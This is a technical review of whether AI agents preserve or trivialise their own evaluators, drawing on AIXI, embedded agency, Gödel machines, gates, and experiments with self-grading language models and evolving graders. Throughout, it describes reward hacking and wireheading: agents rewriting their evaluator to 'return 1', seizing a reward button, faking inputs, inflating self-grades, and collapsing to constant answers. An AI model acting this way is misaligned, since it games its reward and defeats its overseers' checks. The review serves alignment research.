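Engineers could try to extend P5 to an agent's successors by requiring every new utility function to come with two histories that it scores differently. A program could check this quickly, and "return 1" would fail. But a function that returned 1 for every history except one that starts from an illegal chess position would pass, even though it would give every history in a real game the same score. To exclude such functions, the checker would have to determine which histories the agent can reach, and no program can do this for every environment.

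### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised learner that considers every computable environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use it to illustrate what standard theories leave out. At step k, AIXI plans ahead to step m and takes the action that maximises

Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that would have produced the observations and rewards in the history, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A program one bit longer gets half the weight. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until step m. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment may return, on the assumption that AIXI will take the best action at each later step.

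AIXI evaluates a future by adding up its rewards, which is the bracketed sum in its definition. Its actions are symbols sent to the environment, which returns an observation and a reward. The sum isn't part of any program q that AIXI uses to model the environment, so no action can alter it, and AIXI can't represent a change to it. The definition therefore rules out evaluator trivialisation. AIXI can still represent a future in which every reward is 1 whatever it does. If 1 is the maximum reward, no future scores higher, so AIXI would lock a delusion box (a device that alters its inputs) into producing that reward if it could.

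The same separation makes AIXI impossible to build, because AIXI is uncomputable even though it considers only computable environments. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", because agent and environment are made of different stuff. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI therefore falls outside the class that the first one considers.

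Engineers can only run approximations of AIXI, on computers inside the world. Suppose such an approximation plays chess through the faulty interface. Its formula assumes that it will go on taking the best action after any command, so, like an ignorant agent, it has no reason to refuse "return 1". In principle, it could consider a program q in which the environment discards the agent's moves after the command and plays arbitrary ones, since this would produce the same percepts as the damaged agent. But q is probably longer than a program that keeps using the agent's moves, so it starts with less weight, and the agent has no evidence for q until it has used the command.

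In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch examines an AIXI-like agent whose utility function can change. He tests it with Orseau and Ring's "Simpleton Gambit", which offers the agent maximal utility if it agrees to become a Simpleton that takes the same default action forever. Suppose ten steps remain, good play is worth 0.5 a step, and accepting the offer is worth nothing on the present step.

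An agent that adds up the utility it will experience at each step expects 0 + 9 = 9 from accepting and 5 from declining, so it accepts. With only two steps left, it expects 1 from either option. An agent that judges everything by its final utility function always accepts. Heinisch also considers an agent that pursues its present goals as if they would never change, and finds that such an agent is inconsistent over time because it plans for opportunities it will predictably not take. A commenter on the post proposed what Everitt and colleagues later called a realistic agent, which declines the offer.

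### When the agent is part of the world

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the separation between agent and environment. They first let the two share computer memory, so that the environment can modify the agent, and then let the environment carry out all the agent's computations. An evaluator in this framework is a pattern in the environment's memory, and anything that can write to that memory can change the evaluator. Nothing in the framework's construction therefore rules out evaluator trivialisation. Measuring such an agent's success also requires a scoring function outside the environment, because the agent's own function may be overwritten.

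*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) gives a related model in which the agent is an automaton inside the environment's state space. The agent's capacity can't exceed the size of its internal state space, which is finite. It can't hold a utility function over all possible histories, so it has to give the same score to histories it can't tell apart.

Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference that embedding makes by comparing Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

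Emmy's self-knowledge can cause problems even in a simple choice. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. The usual formula for an action's expected utility uses the probability of each outcome given that action. If Emmy already knows that she won't take one of the bills, taking it has probability zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. Only the other option then has a score, so her evaluation of her options is undefined in the sense of the first section, although her utility function hasn't changed.

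Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that looks for a proof that taking the five leads to one amount and taking the ten leads to another. If the proof gives the five a higher value, the agent takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent proved the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because a false condition implies anything. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. Given enough time to search, the agent always makes the mistake of taking the five.

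For incentives to rule out trivialisation, a realistic agent must be able to evaluate both accepting and refusing the change to "return 1". It refuses because it values accepting at 1.4 and refusing at 5. If it can predict its own refusal, it needs a sound way to work out what would have happened had it accepted. Demski and Garrabrant list this as an open problem. Everitt and colleagues avoid it in their theorems by giving the agent a defined value for every action.

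An embedded agent may also keep a preference but fail to act on it. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's work on agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive agent of this kind can put off an important task forever because it always trusts a later version of itself to do it. The agent still ranks doing the task above leaving it undone, but this ranking never affects what it does.

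*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes an embedded agent that computes how well its past actions turned out, records these values with its observations, and learns a model that predicts both. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value. The agent can learn that more computing power leads to higher values without simulating a cleverer version of itself.

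The design also lets the agent's model make predictions about the evaluator. If the model predicted that a command would make all later evaluations return the maximum, the agent would choose that command, as a hedonistic agent would. Hibbard addresses the related danger that the agent will change people to make them easier to please. His agent gives the value 0 to past actions that raised its scores by changing human values. Whether it avoids similar actions in future depends on how well its model generalises. He finds a proof of this hard to imagine and suggests estimating the probability instead.

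### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite all its software, including its utility function, so its protection comes from incentive. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, divides the initial program into a part that acts in the world and a part that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving a target theorem of the form

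u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

where u is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the search might find later, so the machine doesn't accept a small gain that would cost it a larger one. The left-hand side includes everything the new program will go on to do, including further rewrites.

Schmidhuber says that a Gödel machine may change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. If the chess agent were a Gödel machine with true axioms, it could not prove the target theorem for "return 1", because 1.4 is not greater than 5.

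He also describes a relaxed version that replaces ">" with "≥", so that the machine makes any change it can prove harmless. This weakens the protection, because the relaxed machine may replace its utility function with "return 1" if the chess agent would play equally well under it, which the strict machine would not do.

Even the strict machine may discard its evaluator if that saves time. Schmidhuber mentions environments where "reward is maximized by becoming dumb", such as one where the best plan is to repeat a single rewarding action as fast as possible. Suppose the action is pressing a lever, 1,000 steps remain, and the machine spends half its time searching for proofs. It will press the lever 500 times. If it can delete the proof searcher in 10 steps, it will press 990 times. The machine can prove that this is better, so it deletes the searcher. The description of the utility function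 is there for the searcher to use, so the machine may delete that too. It then presses the lever by reflex, with no evaluator left. This was the right choice by the old utility function, provided that the axioms were correct. If someone later moves the lever, the machine will keep pressing in the old place.

The axioms also determine how the machine will try to obtain reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory are "11", and only outside input can change those bits. If the machine's own program could write to them and the axioms described this correctly, the machine could prove that writing "11" at every step is worth more than working, so it would fake the input and keep its utility function. If the axioms contradicted each other, the machine could prove the target theorem for any rewrite, including "return 1".

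Proofs constrain only the rewrites that the machine chooses. Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic machine should reason about probabilities. A hardware error could still overwrite the utility function without any proof.

### Scoring plans with the present evaluator

Demski and Garrabrant use a series of failed safeguards to explain another form of exclusion by incentive. If AIXI's programmers pressed a reward button whenever they liked what it did, AIXI would try to take control of the button. The programmers could move the button into a sealed box inside the agent and even have the box punish attempts to modify it. An agent that understood the arrangement would still try to take control of the box, because its goal is for the box to produce a high number.

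Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should instead run its predictions through the box. If h is the history that a plan would lead to, the two designs maximise different quantities:

- The reward maximiser uses E[ box_later(h) ], the number that the box will produce after the plan.
- The observation-utility agent uses E[ box_now(h) ], the number that the present box gives to the predicted history.

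The first formula gives the highest possible value to a plan to rewrite the box as "return 1". The second gives that plan a low value, because it uses the present box to score the resulting future, in which chess is played badly. Demski and Garrabrant are struck by how completely this changes the problem, since a reward maximiser works against every safeguard but an observation-utility agent has no incentive to hack the box.

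Dewey's rule specifies which function scores the future, but the agent must also foresee its own later behaviour, as a "realistic" agent does. An "ignorant" agent lacks this foresight and may still replace its evaluator with "return 1".

The rule also needs a utility function. If designers can't write one down, they can use Dewey's value learner, which starts with a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it as it learns. *Value learners & wireheading* describes this agent as scoring each possible future with the utility functions it would consider probable in that future. It may therefore gain by influencing what it learns, like the learning agents of Armstrong and colleagues.

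Demski and Garrabrant describe a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that learns its goal from people could give them the drug to make its job easier. It would still distinguish between outcomes, because it would prefer a world with more of the drug. A drug that left people equally content with everything would make the learned evaluation trivial. The present box would approve of giving people that drug if it took their later contentment as evidence of what they had wanted.

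### Agents that accept a change of goal

A realistic agent also refuses useful corrections, so some theorists have designed agents that are indifferent to changes in their goals. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) points out that an agent already has values while it is learning new ones, so it may manipulate the learning process. He shows that this problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no motive to interfere.

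One way to make an agent indifferent to a change is to give it a bonus equal to the value it would otherwise lose. A bonus of 3.6 would make "return 1" worth as much to the chess agent as its present function. This would stop the agent from resisting its designers, but also from refusing "return 1".

The loss is greater when a change is only a risk. Consider again the update that may improve play to 0.6 a step or may overwrite the utility function. A realistic agent accepts this update only if the chance of overwriting is below 20%, because

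0.5 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1) = 5

which is what it would get without the update. Suppose that an indifferent agent receives enough compensation to make the overwritten case worth as much as the improved one. It then values the update at 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9, whatever the risk. It would accept a 90% chance of losing its evaluator.

Designers could limit the compensation to changes they have authorised. The agent would then treat an accidental overwrite as a loss and still avoid risky updates. But it would not resist a trivial function that arrived through the authorised channel, so the protection would depend on the people who control that channel.

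Other agents maximise a function of their expected utility, f(E(U)). A satisficer is a simple case in which f is 1 if expected utility reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 2, the chess agent refuses "return 1" because 1.4 is too low. With a threshold of 1, both options are good enough, so the agent may choose either.

*Agents that don’t become maximisers* considers functions that neither rise nor fall throughout, such as one that is 1 when expected utility lies between 4 and 6 and 0 everywhere else. The idea has some appeal as a safety measure, since it rules out extreme plans. A chess agent whose good play is worth 5 would refuse "return 1". But suppose that its play improves to 1 a step, so that it now expects 10. This is outside the range. If it installs "return 1" after a good move, it expects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. By installing the function with a probability of 60%,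 it can bring its expected utility to

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 5.14

which is just what it wants. It could also get there by playing worse on purpose, so it has no particular need to destroy its evaluator, but it has no reason to avoid doing so.

The post shows that such an agent might choose ignorance. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. Someone removes one at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. If the actions worth 0 and 4 remain and the agent knows this, it can't get more than 4. Both options fall outside the range, so they tie. If it doesn't know what the remaining actions are worth, it expects 5 from either, the average of the three, and is satisfied. An agent that can't modify itself before it learns the values may therefore have reason to erase that information, so that its successor chooses at random. A commenter on the post calls the design highly unstable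 and expects it to modify itself into something else very quickly.

### Automatic gates

Developers can also place the protection outside the agent, in a gate that checks each proposed update. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study what an automatic gate can guarantee. They model an agent as a program p and a proposed replacement as a program q. A score J, which may be impossible to compute, measures how good a program really is. The gate V(p, q) must always finish and return 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it.

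A gate is sound if it accepts only strict improvements, meaning that J(q) > J(p) whenever V(p, q) = 1. It is complete if it accepts all of them. The first theorem is that no gate can be both, even for a very simple score where J is 1 if the program eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise.

The proof takes a program p that outputs 0 and constructs a program q that runs the gate on q's own code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no improvement on p. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

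Several obvious repairs don't help. The same obstacle applies to a search procedure that only has to find one improvement when a list of proposals contains any, and to a gate that makes random choices, if its chance of error is at most one third. Hiding the gate's code makes the fatal update harder for an attacker to construct, but it still exists. The theorems don't apply to gates that consult a human, because such gates are not computable procedures. Moser and colleagues say that their proof techniques are classical and that the theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result on what programs can decide about other programs.

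Despite this impossibility, a gate can still protect against trivial evaluations. It only has to be sound to keep out every replacement that "return 1" makes worse. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and so is one that requires a valid proof of improvement, as a strict Gödel machine does. However, the proof-based gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

A sound gate may still accept a new program with a constant evaluator if the program's tie-breaking rule happens to produce better play, because J depends only on what a program does, not on how its code works. Theorem 16 does not rule this out either.

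The guarantees return if developers limit the gate to running each candidate for at most T steps, considering at most B proposals, and spending a fixed maximum time generating each one. The gate can then test every proposal and return one that improves the time-limited score, if one exists. The self-referring program no longer works because it has to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so it times out.

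But the guarantee now concerns the time-limited score, which can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that shows this. Suppose the first program solves all six tasks, but too slowly for the test. Its time-limited score is 0 and its true score is 6. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail on another. After three updates, both scores are 3, and every update has passed the gate. An evaluator could stop distinguishing between positions in a similar way, if each update kept its scores correct on the tested positions and made them more alike elsewhere. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the slow tasks, and tests on a wider set of positions would reveal where the scores had become alike.

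The theorem applies only if the score J ranks some program above another. If J is constant, no update is an improvement, so a gate that rejects everything is both sound and complete. An agent that had already installed "return 1" and used it to judge updates would therefore have a sound and complete gate by its own standard, and would reject every repair. If it instead accepted any update that scored no worse, it would accept every update, repair or not.

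The table sets out how far each model excludes a trivial evaluation.

| Model | Kind of exclusion | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms | None | A constant utility function satisfies them |
| Savage's axioms | Axiom (P5) | P5 doesn't apply across a change of preferences, and the strict preference may concern unreachable outcomes |
| AIXI | Construction | Any real approximation runs inside the world, where its actions may reach its evaluator |
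| Space-time embedded agent | None | The environment can rewrite the evaluator |
| Gödel machine | Incentive | The axioms must be true and consistent, and the machine may delete its evaluator to save time |
| Observation-utility agent | Incentive | The agent must foresee its own later behaviour, and it may steer a goal that it has to learn |
| Agent indifferent to goal changes | Incentive, but only against changes without compensation | It accepts a trivial function if compensation covers the change |
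| Agent that maximises f(E(U)) | Incentive, for some choices of f | A trivial function may bring expected utility into the desired range |
| Automatic gate | Construction, if the agent can't alter the gate | A sound gate misses real improvements, and a time-limited gate can approve a decline |

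## Experiments with systems that grade themselves or revise their graders

To study how graders fail, researchers have trained language models that score their own answers and built systems that replace their graders as they improve. In all of these experiments, a training algorithm or search program with fixed rules makes the changes. The experiments can therefore show whether a grader stops telling better outputs from worse ones under pressure from an outside process, but not whether a reflective agent would choose to change its own evaluator.

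### A model that sets its own reward

Africa and Ting trained language models to answer a question and then grade the answer from 0 to 1. They wanted to know what happens when the grade is also the reward.

They first prove a lemma about agents that receive their rewards through observations. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that in every state the agent can take an action w that produces an observation worth 1. Actions that only do the task earn at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Always taking w is worth 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. Doing the task once and acting optimally from then on is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

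1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

so the agent always prefers w. For example, if the task earns at most 0.8 a step, each step spent on it costs the agent at least 0.2.

The lemma describes faked percepts, because the reward function stays the same and still ranks a high observation above a low one. In the experiment, the observation is the model's own grade, and taking w means writing any answer and giving it a grade of 1.

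Africa and Ting used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

- **Control:** the model only answers, and its reward is an external score.
- **Honest:** the model also grades itself, but its reward is still the external score.
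- **Selfgrade:** the model's reward is its own grade.

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.55 under Honest, where the models gained nothing by overrating their work, and about 0.92 under Selfgrade, so control of the reward added about 0.37. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 under Selfgrade. Under Honest, it was near zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 under Selfgrade while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under Control. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades, but still got 75% of the answers right.

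The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes a model more likely to repeat whatever text preceded an above-average reward, so training favoured high grades without requiring the models to reason about their rewards. A hedonistic agent, by contrast, installs "return 1" because it has compared the alternatives. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even without a reward, for example to influence whether people deploy them.

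### Inflated grades and trivial grades

Inflated grades can still distinguish good answers from bad ones. Suppose that 5% of a model's summaries are good and that its average grade is 0.95. It might give every summary 0.95, or it might give the good ones 1 and the rest about 0.947. Inflation is 0.90 in both cases, but the first set of grades is trivial and the second identifies every good summary. Grades can also be trivial without being inflated. A model that gets 75% of its answers right and grades all of them 0.75 has zero inflation.

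Africa and Ting report averages, which don't show whether the grades still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. With an average of 0.95, at most 10% of the answers could have a grade of 0.5 or less. A direct test would pair correct answers with incorrect ones and count how often the correct one got the higher grade, with ties counting as half. If every answer got the same grade, the result would be exactly 50%.

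The lemma predicts that inflation will end in triviality if training continues long enough, because the best policy gives everything a grade of 1. Africa and Ting's version of REINFORCE subtracts a running average of past rewards from each new reward. Once every grade is 1, this difference shrinks to zero, and training no longer favours any answer over another. But the rule that turns grades into rewards still gives a higher reward for a grade of 1 than for 0.5, so training would push the model back towards 1 if the model began to grade more strictly.

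### Training on agreement

A model can also reward itself for consistency. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and treated the most common answer as correct. Answers that matched it got a reward of 1, and the others got 0. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems and compared the results with ordinary training on the true answers.

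At first, the method worked almost as well as training on true answers, and at its peak it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on new problems. On DAPO, a difficult set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while training on true answers continued to improve the model. At 16 problems a step, the model had seen 6,400 to 9,600 problems at the peak, less than one pass through the set. On MATH, an easier set of 12,000 problems, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes.

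Accuracy fell at the same time as reward suddenly rose. The model then wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy maximises the reward, because the answers of a model that always gives the same one always match.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar collapse in Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model trained on science questions. At step 846, it answered 0 when asked how much sugar to put in a solution and again when asked the top speed of a wheel. It got the full reward because all its answers agreed. Its written reasoning still contained the right answer in both cases, including 68.4 grams for the sugar, so the model could still solve the problems.

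The agreement reward isn't trivial in general, because it ranks agreement above disagreement. A correct answer of 68.4 grams gets no reward if the other 31 answers are 0. But the reward is trivial among policies that always give the same answer to a given question, because they all earn the full reward, whether they are always right or always say 0. Training pushes the model into this set of policies and then can't improve it further, because each answer's reward is compared with the average reward of the others, and all the rewards are now 1.

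Convergence doesn't always ruin accuracy. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on 30 competition problems, it came to give the same answer each time to nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that on a small set the model settles on an answer to each problem and then stops learning, while a steady supply of new problems keeps pushing it towards giving the same answer to all of them.

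*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes drives the probability of a model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. For example, a model that answers 7 to a problem 40% of the time and gives the correct answer, 9, 35% of the time will end up always answering 7. The proof explains why a model's answers to one question converge, but not why the model ends up giving the same answer to every question.

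Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

- **Stopping early:** they held back 1% of DAPO, with its true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked.
- **Fixed labels:** they took the majority answers from the original model and didn't update them during training. This kept training stable, with similar accuracy.
- **Easier problems:** they trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. The model was still improving after three passes.

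Fixed labels work for much the same reason that a realistic agent refuses "return 1". In both cases, an earlier evaluator judges the later behaviour. A model that answered 0 to everything would earn a reward only where the original model's most common answer was 0.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased versions of each question. Voting accuracy stayed stable with this method but fell sharply in three models with ordinary majority voting. But a model that always answers 0 agrees with itself across rephrased versions, so this agreement doesn't rule out such a policy in principle.

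### Why agreement works at first

Majority voting makes a model more accurate, which is surprising if it only reinforces the model's most common answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by how training combines many problems. Each step adds together the updates from a whole batch of problems, and a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first batch used to train one model, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but to a first approximation the combined update still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them.

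Wrong labels do lasting damage only if they push the model in the same direction. Let B be the number of problems in a batch and ε the fraction with wrong labels. Let ρ_g measure how closely the changes suggested by true labels align from one problem to another, and let ρ_e measure the same for the errors. If the error on a single problem is about as large as the correct change, the size of the misdirected part of the update relative to the correct update is R, where

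R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), R is about 0.22 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.04 for a batch of 10,000. If the errors are as closely aligned as the correct changes, R is about 0.35 for the smaller batch and never falls below 0.30, however large the batch.

Wilson and colleagues found that, at the start of training, the errors from majority voting were 30 to 60 times less aligned than the correct changes. When they flipped up to 30% of the true labels at random, the direction of the update stayed intact, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length destroyed it. Rewarding confident answers worked less well than majority voting, because it favours the same kind of response on every problem.

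The paper predicts that training on agreement will fail when many problems share an error. Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case, since the model makes the same mistake on every problem. The paper measures how errors align only before training and after 10 and 20 steps, so these measurements explain the early success better than the later collapse. Even when training on agreement did not collapse, the model trained on true answers finished ahead.

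### What a fixed grader misses

Keeping the grader fixed prevents it from drifting along with the model, but it can also limit how much the model learns. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) studies a system of three language models: a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them, and a Judge that scores the answers. If the Judge never changes, the Solver eventually learns every distinction the Judge can make. Its answers then all get similar scores, which no longer provide a useful training signal. The Judge can still mark down answers it recognises as bad, but the Solver no longer produces any.

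J-Zero retrains the Judge in every round. Training it on its own scores would reinforce its biases, so Chu and colleagues use pairs of answers and infer which is better from how the models produced them. They rank the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer well. They also rank an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks above one the Solver writes in a single attempt. J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods they compared it with got worse after two. The inferred ranking can be wrong, though. If the system assembles an answer badly, the Judge will learn to prefer the worse of the two.

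*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether criteria still distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Its system, RuHarness, improves an agent's harness (the instructions, tools and memory around a language model). RuHarness reads the records of failed runs and writes criteria such as "the agent checks that its output file exists". A model then labels each criterion as satisfied or violated in each run, without access to the run's outcome. The most useful criteria guide the next changes to the harness.

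A criterion's usefulness depends partly on its discrimination, D, which is the share of failed runs that violate it minus the share of successful runs that do, counting only the runs to which it applies. If 12 of 20 failed runs and 6 of 30 successful runs violate a criterion, D is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If every run violates it, or none does, D is 0. RuHarness rejects a new criterion if it rarely applies, if no failed run violates it, or if more than 90% of all runs and more than 90% of successful runs violate it. A similar test would detect an evaluator reduced to "return 1", because it gives every run the same score.

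Chen and colleagues compared the full system with one that kept its first set of criteria throughout and another that used no criteria. The table shows the percentage of new tasks the agents completed with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the language model.

| Domain | Original agent | No criteria | Fixed criteria | Evolving criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval | 20.0 | 23.1 | 29.2 | 30.8 |
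| Knowledge work | 40.0 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 52.0 |
| Software engineering | 50.0 | 52.8 | 55.6 | 63.9 |
| Writing code | 65.1 | 65.1 | 57.0 | 69.8 |
| Mathematics | 46.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 |
| Average | 44.2 | 45.8 | 44.4 | 53.7 |

On average, fixed criteria gave slightly worse results than no criteria. They hurt results in knowledge work and writing code but helped in the other three domains. The tests were small. Knowledge work had 50 test tasks, so the 10-point difference there amounts to five tasks.

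In knowledge work, the fixed criteria caught a shrinking share of the agent's failures as the search went on. Once an agent stops making the mistake that a criterion describes, both failed and successful runs satisfy it, so D can no longer be positive. Chen and colleagues infer that outdated criteria steered the changes towards problems that no longer mattered. Even in the evolving version, almost 30% of the eligible criteria had no positive diagnostic value by a cautious estimate that combined D with two related measures. The system excluded nearly all of these when choosing which criteria to use.

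The agent's main evaluation never became trivial in this experiment, because the criteria only suggested changes to the harness. A change took effect only if it raised the agent's score on a separate set of tasks, which were always scored the same way.

### Replacing the grader during a search

Few systems rewrite their own evaluators without human review. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator.

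Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a search that revises its evaluators under supervision. It builds on programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edit an agent's code and keep the versions that do well on a fixed benchmark. The new system searches over workspaces, each containing the code for agents that do tasks, evaluators that grade them, and a "meta-agent" that edits all of this code. The search proceeds in stages called epochs:

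1. The system freezes one evaluator for the whole epoch.
2. The meta-agent creates edited copies of promising workspaces, and the frozen evaluator grades the work of the agents in them.
3. Meanwhile, the system tests new evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
4. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best score on those examples takes over. The current evaluator stays if there is a tie.
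5. The system deletes every result that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the rest. It regrades old work only when it needs to.

The score in step 4 is cautious, so that an evaluator can't win through a few lucky verdicts. The system estimates a range for the evaluator's accuracy and uses a value near the bottom, such as the 5th percentile. For example, an evaluator that gets 70 of 100 verdicts right would score about 0.62. If half of the 100 examples are acceptable, an evaluator that accepts everything gets 50 right and scores about 0.42.

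If each estimate of accuracy is within η of the true value on the fixed examples, and the evaluator with the highest estimate takes over, then

accuracy of new evaluator ≥ accuracy of old evaluator − 2η

If the old evaluator is right 70% of the time and the accuracy estimates are off by at most 5 percentage points, the new one must be right at least 60% of the time. A reviewer that always gives the same verdict is right only 50% of the time, so it could not replace the old evaluator. The meta-agent can rewrite an evaluator's code, but a fixed part of the system controls whether the result is installed. The system is therefore closer to the gates of Moser and colleagues than to an agent that chooses its own utility function.

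Iacob and colleagues compare the system with a similar search whose evaluators never change. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, their best agent solved 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for the comparison agent. On Polyglot, another programming test, the figures were 71.7% and 69.9%.

A panel of four automatic reviewers also judged papers written by the agents. With similar resources used for search, the new system's writer had 38.8% of its papers accepted, and the comparison writer had 21.8%. The new system had evolved one of the reviewers, but the other three also accepted more of its writer's papers, on average 42.0% compared with 25.7% of the other writer's.

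The results for mathematical proofs are less clear. The best evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and the comparison agent 3.73, each with a standard error of about 0.4. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the evolved agent scored 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 of a hand-designed agent.

These comparisons show the benefit of revising evaluators, but they don't isolate the benefit of checking each new one against known verdicts. Measuring that would require an experiment in which new evaluators take over without the check. Iacob and colleagues do report a test of step 5. When the system kept the grades from old evaluators, its ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new rankings, because those grades outweighed the new evaluator's.

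Some of the graders gave nearly the same verdict on everything they judged. One of the panel's reviewers accepted 1% of papers by the comparison writer and 2% of papers by the new system's writer, with a margin of error of more than 2 points, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two writers. Another reviewer accepted 12% and 43%, respectively. In the DeepSWE search, only the best code reviewer rejected most of the faulty code.

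An evaluator can also do well on the known examples and badly on new work. The reviewer evolved in the comparison search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this kind of bias, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates but lost some accuracy on the known examples. A reviewer that rejected everything would have earned the full reward for rejecting AI papers, but it would have done badly on the known examples, which included papers that a good reviewer should accept.

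### Gaps in a revised grader

In *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a separate evaluator program for each task. The tasks involve changing files, databases or websites. The model first uses the instructions to create examples of correct, incorrect and almost correct results. It then writes an evaluator that must accept at least 90% of the correct examples and reject at least 80% of the almost correct ones. An evaluator that always returned 1 would fail this test because it would reject nothing. The evaluator stays fixed while the system improves the agent's way of working, and may change only between rounds.

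On 30 tasks with files, the evaluators guided useful improvements. GLM-5.2, a weaker language model, went from 6 correct results to 18, and Claude, a stronger one, went from 27 to 30. Li and colleagues checked these results with a separate program that was supplied by the benchmark and hidden from the system. Its verdicts matched the evaluators' on all 141 examples that the system had created, but on only 113 of 122 results that agents later produced. Of the other nine, the evaluators had wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected six.

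One of the wrongly accepted results came from a task to copy a folder structure. The agent had to put a placeholder file in each of eight empty folders, but the evaluator checked only five of them. It therefore gave the same verdict whether or not the other three placeholders were there. The evaluation was trivial for those three files, although it still ranked results on everything else.

To repair such a gap, the system compares the faulty result with a correct one from the stronger model. It creates pairs of examples that differ only in the missing feature, then has a language model revise the evaluator. The revision must classify the new examples correctly without changing any earlier verdict. All three evaluators eventually met these conditions, but two of the six revision attempts did not. With its revised evaluator, the weaker model completed the folder task. It still failed the other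 two tasks, since improving the evaluator doesn't ensure that the agent can do the task.

After the folder task was solved, the system began another round of revision because it found an extra folder in the result. File synchronisation had created the folder after the agent finished. Li and colleagues excluded this round, which used 3.36 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. This shows that a system looking for gaps in its own grader can mistake an accidental change for a gap.

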